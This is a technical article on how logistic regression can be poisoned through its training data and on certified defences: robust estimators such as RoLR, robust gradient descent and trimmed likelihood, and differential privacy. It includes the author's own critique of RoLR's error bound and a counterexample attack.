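# Certified robustness of logistic regression against data poisoning: robust estimators and differential privacy

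## Logistic regression, data poisoning and what a certificate promises

Logistic regression is a statistical model for questions with two possible answers, such as whether an email is spam or whether a patient has a disease. A program fits the model to training data, which consists of past cases with known answers, and the fitted model gives a probability for each new case. Data poisoning means changing, adding or removing training cases to change the resulting model. Attackers often have the opportunity because much training data comes from outsiders, such as web pages, user profiles and messages sent to a filter. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on the spam filter SpamBayes, which uses a different simple model. In that attack, spam filled with words from legitimate mail raised the spam score of legitimate mail.

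Two families of defence come with mathematical proofs. Robust estimators fit the model so that a minority of bad points cannot dominate the result. Differentially private learners add random noise to training so that no single record has much influence on the result. Either proof can yield a certificate, which is a limit on the damage that any attack within a stated budget can do.

### Fitting the model

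Each training point has p features, collected in a vector x, and a label y, which is 1 or 0. The model has one coefficient per feature, collected in θ. Multiplying each feature by its coefficient and adding up gives the score z = θ·x. (Most models add a constant, the intercept, which works like the coefficient of a feature that always equals 1.) The logistic function σ turns the score into a probability:

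P(y = 1 | x) = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of −2 gives 12%. To get a yes-or-no answer, one usually predicts yes when the probability is above 50%, which is when the score is positive.

The logistic loss measures how badly the model did on one point. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual label. For a point with score z, this is log(1 + e^(−z)) if the label is 1 and log(1 + e^z) if the label is 0. At a score of 2, the loss is 0.13 if the label is 1 and 2.13 if the label is 0. For confident mistakes, the loss grows roughly linearly with the size of the score. This loss is the negative log-likelihood of the model, as *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) explains, so statisticians call the ordinary fit the maximum likelihood estimator.

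In practice a ridge penalty usually joins the loss. It charges the model for long coefficient vectors, and the learner minimises

(1/n) Σ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + (Λ/2)‖θ‖²

where n is the number of training points, ‖θ‖ is the length of θ and Λ is the regularisation strength. With Λ above zero there is exactly one minimiser. Papers differ in their scaling, which matters when one compares their constants. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, sum the loss instead of averaging it and add λ‖θ‖², so their λ equals nΛ/2.

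### Why one point can turn the curve

A training point acts on the fit through its gradient, the direction and strength with which it pushes on the coefficients. For the logistic loss the gradient of one point is

(σ(z) − y) · x

The factor in brackets is the difference between the predicted probability and the label, so its size never exceeds 1. The factor x has no limit, so a point with features a thousand times larger than those of the other points can contribute a gradient up to a thousand times larger, provided the model gets it wrong.

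*Robust Logistic Regression and Classification* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2014), which introduced the robust estimator RoLR, illustrates this with a one-feature example. The clean points follow an S-shaped curve, with negatives on one side and positives on the other. Corrupting one negative point so that it lies nearer the positives moves the fitted curve far from the true one and causes wrong predictions on some clean points.

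An even simpler case, without intercept or penalty, shows the arithmetic (own calculation). There are 100 clean points, half at x = 1 and half at x = −1, and 90 of them have the label that matches their sign. The ordinary fit gives a slope of about 2.2 and classifies those 90 points correctly. An attacker then adds one point at x = −80 with label 1. At a slope of zero, the clean points contribute 40 to the gradient of the log-likelihood and the new point contributes −0.5 × 80 = −40. The fitted slope is therefore exactly zero, and the model predicts 50% for every point. If the attacker moves the added point to −200, the slope becomes −0.007. Its sign is now wrong, so the model misclassifies 90 of the 100 clean points. With an intercept, the damage is milder because the model classifies every clean point as positive and gets half of them wrong.

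The slope goes to zero, and *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in the Logistic Regression* (Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck, 2002) proved that this is the general pattern for the unpenalised fit. Added outliers can never send its coefficients to infinity, but two well-placed outliers per feature can bring all the slopes arbitrarily close to zero. The construction puts two points with opposite labels at the same spot, far out along each feature's axis. Any coefficient vector that is not close to zero gives a large score at one or more of these spots, and hence a large loss on one of the two labels there. An intercept large enough to cancel those scores would ruin the fit on the original data. Setting all coefficients to zero gives a loss of only log 2 per point, so the fitted slopes end up close to zero. The number of outliers needed does not grow with the dataset size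 n, so the breakdown point (the smallest poisoned share at which an estimator's error guarantee becomes worthless) tends to zero as n grows.

Real data can be more fragile than the theorem requires. Croux and colleagues took 39 medical observations with two features, on whether blood vessels in the skin constrict after a breath, and added one point, making 2.5% of the data poisoned. The fit barely changed when the point was far out on the side that matched its label, but when it was far out on the wrong side, both slopes fell to zero and the share of correct classifications dropped close to 50%, the rate expected from random guessing. This collapse is also hard to notice because the standard errors stay unremarkable when the slopes vanish, whereas they become very large when the coefficients do.

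Outliers that shrink coefficients can also disrupt feature selection. In *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion*, Chi and Scott (2011) added 5 and then 10 outliers to a one-feature example, and the slope shrank towards zero each time. They then added 999 irrelevant features and used a penalty that discards weak features. With the outliers present, the relevant feature's coefficient shrank until it was indistinguishable from those of the irrelevant features.

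### What the attacker may do

In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attacker controlling a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. This definition covers many kinds of attacker, and a certificate against one kind can be worthless against another.

Costa and colleagues study an attacker who adds a fixed number of points with preset labels and chooses their features to maximise the loss on the clean data. This attacker leaves the honest data in place, whereas one who replaces points also removes honest data. In most datasets the two classes overlap, which keeps the coefficients of an unpenalised fit finite. Added points cannot remove this overlap, but replacing the overlapping points can, and the loss then keeps falling as the coefficients grow without bound. Croux and colleagues cite an earlier proof that this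 happens to any sensible estimator, robust or not, after the same number of replacements. A ridge penalty prevents this growth. In the scaling used above, a bound by Costa and colleagues keeps ‖θ‖ below √(log 2 / Λ), about 8.3 for Λ = 0.01 (own conversion), whatever the attacker inserts. But the penalty limits only the length of the coefficient vector, so an attacker can still shrink the vector or change its direction.

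A weaker attacker can only flip labels. Flipping a point's label changes its gradient by exactly x at any given θ, so the damage per point depends on the features that honest contributors supplied. *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (2016) makes the same distinction through influence functions, which measure the effect of a tiny amount of contamination. For the ordinary fit, the influence of a wrong label alone is bounded, but a misclassified point with extreme features has a large influence. Label flipping can still do harm because many moderate effects add up. Goldblum and colleagues report effective label-flipping attacks on logistic regression by attackers without access to the model's internals. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) still uses logistic regression as one of its three test models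 for label flipping at several poisoning rates.

How far poisoned points can lie from the origin matters at least as much as how many there are. Feng and colleagues allow outliers of any size. Costa and colleagues scale every feature to between 0 and 1, which caps the length of x at √p, or 28 for an image with 784 pixels. The defender can often impose a similar bound by rejecting or clipping oversized features before training.

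Attackers also differ in aim and in knowledge. Untargeted attacks degrade the model overall, while targeted attacks aim at particular inputs, such as one person's loan application. A certificate covers every attack within the budget, so it has to hold against the best-informed attacker. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) describes such an attacker for a randomised learner. The attacker can change, add or delete up to k items and knows the full training set, the algorithm and the distribution of its noise, but not the noise actually drawn.

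### Counting the poisoned points

Budgets come in two units that are easy to confuse. The poisoned share α is the number of poisoned points divided by all points, k/n. The outlier ratio ρ is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. Feng and colleagues use the ratio, although they call it the "outlier fraction" and write it as λ. Their headline theoretical limit is ρ = 0.56. For every 100 clean points that allows 56 poisoned ones, so 56 out of 156, which is 36%. In general

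α = ρ / (1 + ρ) and ρ = α / (1 − α)

The difference between the ratio ρ and the share of bad data hardly matters for small attacks (at ρ = 0.1, the share is 9.1%), but it matters for large ones. At ρ = 1, half the data is bad, and at ρ = 1.2, the highest ratio in their simulations, 55% is.

### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Differential privacy began as a way to protect the people in a dataset. The idea is that the output of a computation should look nearly the same whether or not any one person's record were different. Formally, a randomised learner M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

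P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A small ε means strong privacy. The term δ is a small allowance for exceptions, and the case δ = 0 is called pure differential privacy. If S is the set of models the attacker wants, the same inequality limits how much a single poisoned record can raise the probability of getting one of them.

Attackers with more than one record run into group privacy. One can get from the clean data to the poisoned data by changing one record at a time, and each step costs at most another factor e^ε. For training sets D and D′ that differ in k records, pure differential privacy therefore gives

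P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^(kε) · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

This protection weakens exponentially as the number of poisoned records grows. Suppose ε = 0.1 and a clean run has a 1% chance of producing a model that suits the attacker. Ten poisoned records can raise that chance to at most 2.7% (own calculation). With fifty poisoned records, or 0.5% of a training set of 10,000, the factor is 148 and the limit exceeds 100%, so the inequality no longer gives any guarantee.

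A robust estimator such as RoLR discounts only the training points that look suspicious, while a differentially private learner limits the influence of every point and so doesn't have to detect which ones are poisoned.

### Three kinds of promise

"Certified" can mean at least three things in this literature, and they are not interchangeable.

Feng and colleagues prove **a bound on the distance between learned and true coefficients** for RoLR. The bound assumes that the clean points come from a logistic model with some true coefficient vector and well-behaved features, and it holds with high probability over the draw of those points. On real data, no true vector may exist. Even where one does, a small distance between the coefficients does not guarantee accurate individual predictions. If the learned vector lies within 0.5 of the true one, the score of a point of length 3 can still be off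 by 1.5, enough to lower a true probability of 82% to 50% (own calculation). A learner can also meet a bound of 1 or more while ignoring the data, because Feng and colleagues scale the true vector to length 1, which puts an output of all zeros at a distance of 1. A high breakdown point does not rule out such useless estimators either. *Breakdown and groups*, a paper on the theory of breakdown points, notes that in logistic regression a constant estimator attains the maximum breakdown point, 1.

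**A bound on the attacker's expected gain** needs no assumption about where the clean data came from. Ma and colleagues define a loss that the attacker wants to minimize, for instance the squared distance between the learned coefficients and the attacker's target, and average it over the learner's noise. If the loss is never negative and the learner has pure differential privacy, k poisoned items cannot push this average below e^(−kε) times its value on clean data. With ε = 0.1 and ten poisoned items, that limit is about 37% of the clean-data value. But the bound applies only to the average, and the defender typically deploys one model, which may come from an unlucky draw of the noise. The bound is also relative to the private model trained on clean data, so it does not guarantee a good model if the noise has already made that one poor.

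**A pointwise certificate** is a proof that the model's prediction for a given input stays the same under every poisoning within the budget. This is probably the guarantee that matters to a person whose loan application is being decided. Because each certificate covers only one input, a defender has to report the share of test inputs that receive one. The prediction made from the data at hand can be wrong and still be certified. For example, a model that rejects every applicant regardless of its training data would receive a certificate on every input.

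## The RoLR estimator and its error bound

RoLR looks for the direction in feature space that agrees best with the labels, rather than fitting the logistic curve by maximum likelihood. For each candidate direction, it ignores the points that agree most. Feng and colleagues built RoLR from two earlier ideas. Their error bound does not hold as printed, and the share of poisoned data that RoLR can withstand shrinks as the number of features grows, although they concluded from the bound that RoLR can withstand 36%.

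In this section, labels are +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, and m is the number of clean points (n in the RoLR paper), so ρ = k/m. The true coefficient vector β* has length 1, and β is any candidate for it.

### Correlation instead of likelihood

The product y⟨β, x⟩ measures how well a candidate β agrees with one training point. It is the score ⟨β, x⟩ with the sign reversed for negative points, so a positive product means that β puts the point on the correct side. Plan and Vershynin (2012), in *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression*, estimate β* by maximising the sum of these products over a set of vectors of length at most 1. The limit on length is needed because doubling β doubles the sum.

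To see why this works, suppose the features are independent standard normal variables, as Plan and Vershynin assume. Let a = ⟨β, β*⟩ measure the alignment between β and β*, so that a is 1 when β = β* and 0 when the two are at right angles. The average of y⟨β, x⟩ is then ηa, where η is a constant that depends on how noisy the labels are. For logistic regression with a true vector of length 1, η is about 0.41 (own calculation). So β* has the highest average of all permitted vectors. The method recovers only the direction of the coefficient vector, so its length, which determines how close the predicted probabilities are to 0 or 1, must be obtained another way.

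Plan and Vershynin also prove a version that holds under adversarial label flips, but it assumes the features are uncorrupted. If an attacker controls the features too, one point with a very large x can dominate the sum.

The remedy comes from linear regression, where *Robust High Dimensional Sparse Regression and Matching Pursuit* (Chen, Caramanis and Mannor, 2013) replaced the inner product of a feature column and the responses with a trimmed one. The trimmed inner product multiplies the entries pair by pair, discards the k products that are largest in absolute value, and adds up the rest. Any corrupted product that remains is no larger in absolute value than a clean product that the trimming discards.

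### Filtering, trimming and the linear program

RoLR needs the data and an upper bound on k. It begins by discarding every point with ‖x‖ ≥ T, where

T = 4 · √((log p + log m) / m)

On the remaining points it then solves this problem:

maximise, over all β with ‖β‖ ≤ 1, the sum of the m smallest values of yᵢ⟨β, xᵢ⟩

Suppose one of five points may be bad, and a candidate β gives the products 0.5, −0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 40. RoLR drops the 40 and adds the rest, giving this candidate a total of 1.5. Another candidate gives different products, so RoLR may drop a different point.

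Trimming limits how much poisoned points can add to a direction's total. The total is the sum of the m smallest values, which cannot exceed the sum over any other m points. As long as the filter keeps the m clean points, no direction can therefore get a higher total than the clean data alone would give it. So an attacker cannot make RoLR return a direction that points away from β* (own deduction). With plenty of clean data, any such direction has a negative total, and RoLR ranks it below the zero vector, whose total is always 0.

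RoLR's trimming puts no lower limit on the products. It sorts the signed values and keeps the most negative, whereas Chen and colleagues trim by absolute value, which removes large products of either sign. A poisoned point that strongly contradicts β* therefore stays in the sum when RoLR evaluates β*, and only the length filter limits the damage, to at most T per point. A reviewer of the paper by Feng and colleagues described RoLR as trimming by absolute value and asked why the filter was necessary, since trimming should already omit points with large features. That would be true if RoLR did trim by absolute value.

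The ceiling and the filter together give an error bound (own derivation). Let M be the largest clean value of y⟨β*, x⟩. When RoLR evaluates β*, each poisoned point in the sum subtracts at most T and displaces a clean point worth at most M. The total for β* is then at least its clean sum minus k(M + T). The winning vector β̂ has at least as high a total, and its clean sum is at least as high as its total. So the clean sums of β̂ and β* differ by at most k(M + T) in favour of β*. Dividing by m, and using the average ηa from above, gives, apart from sampling error,

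‖β̂ − β*‖² ≤ 2ρ(M + T) / η

What matters is how far out a poisoned point may lie, compared with how much an average clean point contributes.

A sum of smallest values looks awkward to optimise, but it has a convenient second form. Pick a cut-off c, start from m·c, and subtract the shortfall c − v for every value v below c. The result is largest when c is the m-th smallest value, and it then equals the sum of the m smallest. With the values −1, 2 and 5 and m = 2, the cut-off 2 gives 4 − 3 = 1, which is indeed −1 + 2. RoLR can therefore choose β, c and the shortfalls ξᵢ together:

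maximise m·c − Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ⟨β, xᵢ⟩ ≥ c − ξᵢ, ξᵢ ≥ 0 and ‖β‖ ≤ 1

This is a linear program with an added limit on the norm of β. It is convex, so a standard solver finds the global optimum.

The program printed in the paper contains an error (own observation). Feng and colleagues write ν for −c and require ν ≥ 0, so the cut-off c can never be positive. The objective then never exceeds 0, and the zero vector reaches 0 on every dataset. If the two classes overlap, no other vector reaches 0, so the printed program returns the zero vector even on clean data. The error comes from a step in the derivation that lets the sum include at most m points instead of exactly m. Allowing ν to take either sign fixes it.

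### Theorem 1 and the 36% figure

The theorem rests on the average clean product η. Lemma 3 in the RoLR paper puts η between a lower limit φ₊ and an upper limit φ₋:

φ₊ = (σₓ²/3) · sech²((1 + σₑ²)/2)

φ₋ = σₓ²/3 + (σₓ²/6) · sech²((1 + σₑ²)/2)

Here sech is 1/cosh, σₓ² describes the spread of the clean features and σₑ² is the variance of extra random noise in the scores. With σₓ = 1 and no extra noise, the limits are 0.26 and 0.46, and the value of 0.41 computed above lies between them. (The lemma also prints an exact formula for η, but it lacks a factor σₓ²/2 and would give 0.83, outside the lemma's own limits.)

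Theorem 1 then states that, with probability above 1 − 4e^(−cm/8) for some constant c,

‖β̂ − β*‖ ≤ 2ρ·φ₋/φ₊ + [2(ρ + 4 + 5√ρ)/φ₊]·√(p/m) + [8ρσₓ²/φ₊]·√((log p + log m)/m)

The poisoning term, 2ρ·φ₋/φ₊, is proportional to ρ, the ratio of the k bad points to the m good ones. It does not shrink with more data if that ratio stays the same.

Even without an attacker (ρ = 0), the sampling term equals 8/φ₊ · √(p/m), or about 30.5 · √(p/m) in the noiseless case. With 20 features, it takes about 4,700 clean points to bring this term alone below 2, the largest possible distance between two vectors of length 1 (own calculation). One reviewer remarked that such bounds are probably too loose for practical quantitative use.

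The last term, the filter term, equals 2ρT/φ₊ when σₓ = 1. It bounds the harm from poisoned points short enough to pass the filter, and it has the same form as T's contribution to the bound derived above.

Feng and colleagues get their headline figure by letting p/m go to zero, which in their scaling removes both the sampling term and the filter term. With σₓ = 1 and no extra noise, φ₋/φ₊ is 0.4644/0.2622 = 1.77, and what remains is

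‖β̂ − β*‖ ≤ 3.54ρ

They call the bound non-trivial as long as it is below 2. This requires ρ ≤ 0.56, or 36% of the data.

A distance of 2 is a lenient standard, because RoLR may return the zero vector, which is only 1 away from the true parameter. The bound guarantees a smaller error than this uninformative answer only if 3.54ρ < 1, so ρ < 0.28, meaning that less than 22% of the data is poisoned (own calculation).

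Theorem 1 may also be missing a square. It bounds the distance itself, whereas Lemma 4 in the paper converts a loss of correlation into a squared distance, and Plan and Vershynin also bound the squared distance. If the square belongs there, the guarantee at ρ = 0.1 is 0.60 instead of 0.35. The 22% limit stays the same because it is where the bound equals 1, and 1 squared is 1.

Theorem 2 covers a different problem, where the label is the sign of ⟨β*, x⟩ plus noise. Clean points then agree more strongly with β*, and η rises to √(2/π), about 0.80, when there is no noise. The poisoning term becomes 2ρ. With the threshold of 2, this would allow ρ = 1, where poisoned points make up half the data.

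### The scale of the features

The paper defines a clean point as one whose features have mean zero and covariance Σ/m, so the features shrink as the dataset grows. But the limits φ₊ and φ₋ in Lemma 3 are correct for features with variance σₓ², not σₓ²/m.

Doubling the features and halving the coefficients in logistic regression leaves every probability unchanged, so one choice of scale is free. Feng and colleagues use it to set the length of β* to 1, and they told a reviewer who asked about this that the features can always be rescaled. Also fixing the features' variance at 1/m is a second choice, and it changes the problem. A typical score then has size 1/√m. With 10,000 clean points, that is 0.01, so the model gives a typical point a probability of 50.25% or 49.75%, and the labels are nearly random.

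More data doesn't help, because the signal in each point weakens as fast as the number of points grows. Suppose a learner only has to decide whether the true vector is β* or −β*. The best test adds up y⟨β*, x⟩ over all the points and checks the sign. If the true vector is β*, this sum has a mean of about 1/2 and a standard deviation of about 1, whatever the number of points m. The sum is then negative 31% of the time (own calculation), so even the best possible learner picks the wrong vector that often on clean data.

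Theorem 1 cannot hold for such data. With 20 features, a million clean points and no attacker, it bounds the error below 0.14 with probability close to 1. A learner that accurate could tell β* from −β* almost every time. The paper's proofs are in a supplement, but no proof could make the theorem hold here, since the 31% applies to every estimator.

Signal strength is a standard part of the theory. Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, study how the number of samples needed with standard normal features depends on the "inverse temperature", which controls the signal-to-noise ratio. Dividing the features by √m has the same effect as keeping them fixed and shrinking the true vector to length 1/√m.

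The scaling probably comes from linear regression, where it is harmless. Chen and colleagues also give the features variance 1/n, which they say is "simply for normalization", but they scale the noise in the responses by the same factor, so the signal-to-noise ratio does not change. In logistic regression, the noise comes from the random draw of a label, and changing the units does not reduce it.

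The obvious repair is to give the clean features unit variance, as Lemma 3 requires. The threshold then becomes 4 · √(log p + log m), and the filter term becomes

(8ρ/φ₊) · √(log p + log m)

This no longer vanishes. With p = 20, m = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, it is 9.6, far above the maximum distance of 2. It falls below 2 only if ρ is under about 2%, and this limit on ρ tightens as m grows (own calculation). Feng and colleagues claim in their abstract, without mentioning a scale, that RoLR is robust to "a constant fraction of adversarial outliers", but this does not follow from the repaired bound.

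One reviewer came close to this problem, pointing out that T tends to zero as n grows, so the filter would discard more points with more data. The reviewer also asked what proportion it removed in the simulations. Feng and colleagues replied that T is proportional to the expected size of the clean points, whose variance falls with n under their assumption, and that one can change T under other assumptions. The filter had removed no clean points in their experiments.

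The reply explains why T and the clean points shrink together, but not why clean points should shrink. It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's experiments, which used 1,000 clean points with 20 features of unit variance. For those settings, the printed formula gives T = 0.40, but a typical clean point has length 4.5, so the filter would have deleted almost all the clean points. The experiments must have used a different threshold or scale.

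The filter has another problem in high dimensions, even in the paper's own scaling. The formula for T comes from a lemma about the largest of many single numbers, but the algorithm compares T with the length of a vector. With identity covariance, a clean point has length about √(p/m), which exceeds T once p is larger than 16(log p + log m). For 60,000 images with 784 pixels, a clean point has length about 28/√m and T is only 16.8/√m, so the filter would again delete nearly all the clean data (own calculation).

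### A counterexample with unit variance

A simple attack shows directly that RoLR cannot tolerate a constant fraction of corrupted samples (own counterexample), even if it does much better in practice than the repaired bound guarantees.

In this example, the clean points have p = 20 independent standard normal features and labels from the logistic model, with no extra noise. The attacker adds one poisoned point for every ten clean ones, so ρ = 0.1 and α = 9.1%. All the poisoned points lie at −4.47β* and have the label +1. The number 4.47 is √20, the typical length of a clean point. A length filter that caught the poisoned points would also remove the roughly 46% of clean points that are longer.

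For a candidate with positive alignment a, each poisoned point contributes −4.47a. Consider the total from all the poisoned points and a random nine-tenths of the clean ones. Together these are m points, and for large m their total, divided by m, is

a · (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.47) = −0.08a

RoLR adds only the m smallest values, so its total is at most this sum and is therefore negative. A candidate with negative alignment has a negative clean sum, which the poisoned points cannot raise. A candidate orthogonal to β* gets zero from every poisoned point and values symmetric about zero from the clean ones. Trimming removes the largest positive values, which leaves a total of about −0.18 per clean point.

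Every direction thus has a negative total, so RoLR returns the zero vector. Its error is 1, whereas the published asymptotic bound is 0.35, or 0.60 with the square restored. The model gives every input a probability of 50%, the same collapse that Croux and colleagues described for the ordinary fit. On these data the ordinary fit is about −0.02β*, so RoLR offers almost no improvement over it.

The paper's derivation of the 36% assumes the estimate has length exactly 1. Enforcing that here would make the result worse, because the total falls steadily as the alignment rises from 0 to 1. The unit vector that maximizes the total is therefore at right angles to β* or points away from it, with an error of at least 1.41.

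The same calculation shows how the limit depends on the number of features. Poisoned points of typical clean length √p bring every total below zero once ρ exceeds 0.41/(√p + 0.41):

| Features p | Outlier ratio ρ that suffices | Poisoned share α |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.085 | 7.8% |
| 100 | 0.040 | 3.8% |
| 784 | 0.015 | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.4% |

These are upper limits on what RoLR can tolerate, since a better attack may need fewer points. For example, with 20 features and 100,000 clean points, the repaired threshold is 15.2, so the attacker can give the poisoned points a length just below that. A ratio of 2.6% is then enough to make RoLR return the zero vector.

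In the same example, the bound derived earlier, 2ρ(M + T)/η, guarantees an error below 1 as long as ρ is under about 1%. More generally, a sensible filter has to let through points with lengths of order √p, because clean points are that long. RoLR then withstands a ratio of order 1/√p, up to logarithmic factors, and the attack shows that it cannot withstand much more. Chen and colleagues prove that the linear-regression method behind RoLR tolerates a similar ratio, of order 1/(√s · log p), where s is the number of features with non-zero coefficients. If all the features matter, s equals p and the ratio again shrinks with √p.

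Theorem 2 fails in the same way, and here the contradiction holds at any scale. If labels are noiseless signs, shrinking all the features by √m doesn't change the labels, and it shrinks clean and poisoned products by the same factor. With η = 0.80 and p = 20, the attack works once ρ reaches 0.15. At ρ = 0.2 and large m, the theorem allows an error of at most 0.4, but the poisoned points pass the printed filter and RoLR returns zero, which has an error of 1.

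RoLR can return the zero vector even when no data are poisoned. Two reviewers objected that users rarely know the number of outliers. Feng and colleagues answered that an upper bound is enough, and that users can set it to half of all the points. This is reasonable for sign labels without noise, because every clean point agrees with β* and the smaller half of the products still has a positive sum. In the logistic model with unit variance, many clean labels contradict β*. The smaller half of the products then has a negative sum even at β*, so RoLR returns zero on clean data. The same happens whenever the user sets RoLR to ignore more than about 27% of the points (own calculation), for example to protect against 36% poisoning.

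Two later papers cite RoLR without addressing its theorem. Zhu and Zhou (2017), in *Taming heavy-tailed features by shrinkage*, describe RoLR as ignoring observations with large feature values, which fits its filter better than its trimming. Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*, list it among earlier work on robust logistic regression. Their method for corrupted features also starts with a filter, but that filter requires the covariance of the clean features. The poisoned points in the counterexample have ordinary length, but because they all lie in one place, they raise the mean square of the features along β* from 1 to 2.7. A filter that uses the clean covariance can look for this kind of excess.

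## Later robust estimators and how their error grows with the poisoned share

RoLR tolerates less poisoning as the number of features grows because its length filter misses poisoned points of ordinary length, even when they all lie along one line. Later estimators measure how much the data vary in each direction, which exposes points concentrated along a line. In the attack on RoLR with 784 features, the poisoned 1.4% of the data raise the mean square along their line from 1 to about 12 (own calculation).

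The error bounds of the best later methods depend only weakly on p, or not at all. But the theorems leave their constants unspecified, so they show how the error grows with the poisoned share α, but not how large it is.

### Why a shifted average shows up in the variance

Suppose a share α of the points shifts the average of a dataset by a distance Δ in some direction. The poisoned points must then lie Δ/α away from the clean ones on average. Two groups that far apart add

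α(1 − α)(Δ/α)² = (1 − α)Δ²/α

to the variance in that direction. If 1% of the points shift the average by a tenth of a standard deviation, they must lie ten standard deviations out on average, and they roughly double the variance (own calculation).

A filter finds the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance there is larger than clean data would produce, it removes the points furthest from the average along that direction and repeats the process. Because poisoned points cause most of the excess variance, the filter mostly removes poisoned points. Once no direction has more than, say, twice the clean variance, the remaining poisoned points can shift the average by at most about √α standard deviations, a limit that does not depend on p.

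### Robust gradient descent

Ordinary gradient descent fits a model by repeatedly moving its coefficients a small step against the average gradient of the training points. A few extreme gradients can dominate that average. *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (Prasad, Suggala and colleagues, 2018) replaces it with a robust estimate of the mean gradient.

The first gradient step resembles RoLR. When all coefficients are zero, every predicted probability is 50%, and a point's gradient is −½yx with labels of ±1. The robust mean of these gradients estimates −½ times the average of yx, the same average that RoLR's correlation is based on. An earlier estimator that Prasad and colleagues cite computes the coefficients directly from robust averages, but it requires standard normal features and its error grows with the length of the true vector θ*. Taking further gradient steps avoids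 both problems.

The mean estimator comes from earlier work by Lai, Rao and Vempala. It first discards gross outliers. Then, unlike a filter, it uses the variance to split the space, separating the half of the directions with the most variance from the half with the least. In the low-variance half, poisoned points cannot have shifted the average much, so the plain average is good enough. The estimator repeats the procedure on the other half until one direction is left, where it averages the values left after trimming. With 784 features this takes about ten rounds.

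For logistic regression, after enough gradient steps, the bound is

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C · √(log p) · (√α + γ)

where γ is a sampling term that goes to zero as the dataset grows. The theorem requires features with bounded eighth moments (so extreme values must be rare), a cap on the length of the coefficient vector, and a poisoned share below some unspecified constant. Going from 20 to 10,000 features raises √(log p) from 1.7 to 3.0, whereas √p goes from 4.5 to 100.

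The constant C depends on how strongly the labels follow the features. The estimated gradient is zero where the algorithm converges, so the true gradient there is no larger than the estimation error. If the loss has a curvature of at least τ in every direction, the true gradient is at least τ times the distance to θ*. The error in the coefficients is then at most the gradient error divided by τ (own simplification of their proof). With standard normal features, the smallest curvature at θ* is 0.14 when θ* has length 1 and 0.008 when it has length 5. The same gradient error therefore allows a coefficient error about 17 times as large at length 5 as at length 1, or 3.5 times as large relative to the length of θ* (own calculation).

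The sampling term can also be much larger than the poisoning term. For 60,000 images with 784 pixels, 1% poisoning and a 1% chance of failure, the formula for γ gives 2.6, while √α is only 0.1. The same constant multiplies both, so the comparison holds whatever its value. Reducing γ to 0.1 would take about ten billion images, or about seven million points with only 20 features (own calculation). The proof also uses a fresh batch of data for every gradient step, which raises the requirement further, although Prasad and colleagues expect that a better proof could avoid this.

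The attacker in this theorem is weaker than many real ones. Prasad and colleagues use Huber's contamination model, where each point independently has probability α of coming from an arbitrary but fixed distribution. This model does not cover an attacker who inspects the data before choosing which points to replace.

Their logistic regression experiment is also a fairly easy test, because a simple filter on the length of the feature vectors would probably have caught the outliers. They flipped the labels of one class among the outliers and scaled up those outliers' features by a factor that grew with p. As p grew, the ordinary fit came to mislabel nearly every test point, while the error of robust gradient descent rose only linearly with α.

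### Newton steps, Sever and trimmed gradients

Newton's method needs fewer steps than gradient descent because it also uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. *Robust empirical risk minimization via Newton's method* (Ioannou, Pydi and Loh, 2023) estimates both the gradient and the Hessian robustly, treating the Hessian as a vector with p² entries. Using Newton's method reduces the number of steps from order log(1/α) to order log log(1/α), which is a small reduction because gradient descent already needs few steps.

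The error bound grows to order p√(α log p), and it returns to √(α log p) only under additional assumptions, for instance that any four features are independent. Neighbouring pixels in an image clearly violate this. The running time grows as p⁶, which for 784 features means about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations per step before constants and logarithms. Ioannou and colleagues suggest a version that needs less computation in high dimensions, but only conjecture how well it converges.

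Sever, an algorithm by Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), can be wrapped around an existing training program. As Ioannou and colleagues describe it, Sever trains a model on all the data, computes every point's gradient at the fitted coefficients, removes the points with outlying gradients and trains again. The variance argument applies here too. At the fitted coefficients the gradients of the remaining points average to zero, so the gradients of any remaining poisoned points must together cancel those of the clean points. If the poisoned gradients do not inflate the variance, the average clean gradient is at most of order √α, and dividing by the curvature gives a coefficient error of the same order (own inference).

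A cheaper option is to trim each coordinate of the gradient separately. Liu, Li and Caramanis (2019), in *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation*, do this for models in which only s of the p features matter. For each feature they discard the largest and smallest gradient values and average the rest, and after every step they keep only the largest coefficients. Their error bound for logistic regression is of order

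α√s · log(np) + √(s log p / n)

The method needs only about s log p training points, whereas robust gradient descent needs more than p. But because it trims each coordinate separately, its error again grows with the number of coordinates. A poisoned share α can shift each coordinate by an amount of order α, and over s coordinates these shifts add up to a distance of order α√s. The method of Liu and colleagues therefore tolerates a poisoned share of order 1/(√s · log(np)). Chen and colleagues proved the same limit, up to logarithmic factors, for linear regression.

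### Trimmed maximum likelihood

Awasthi and colleagues analysed a much older idea, which is to fit the model, drop the points it explains worst and fit again. For logistic regression the loop works as follows:

1. Start with all coefficients at zero.
2. Keep the (1 − 2α)n points that are most likely under the current model.
3. Refit by maximum likelihood on those points, with a cap on the length of the coefficient vector.
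4. Repeat until the average log-likelihood improves by less than α².

This is the reverse of RoLR's trimming, which drops the points that agree most with a candidate.

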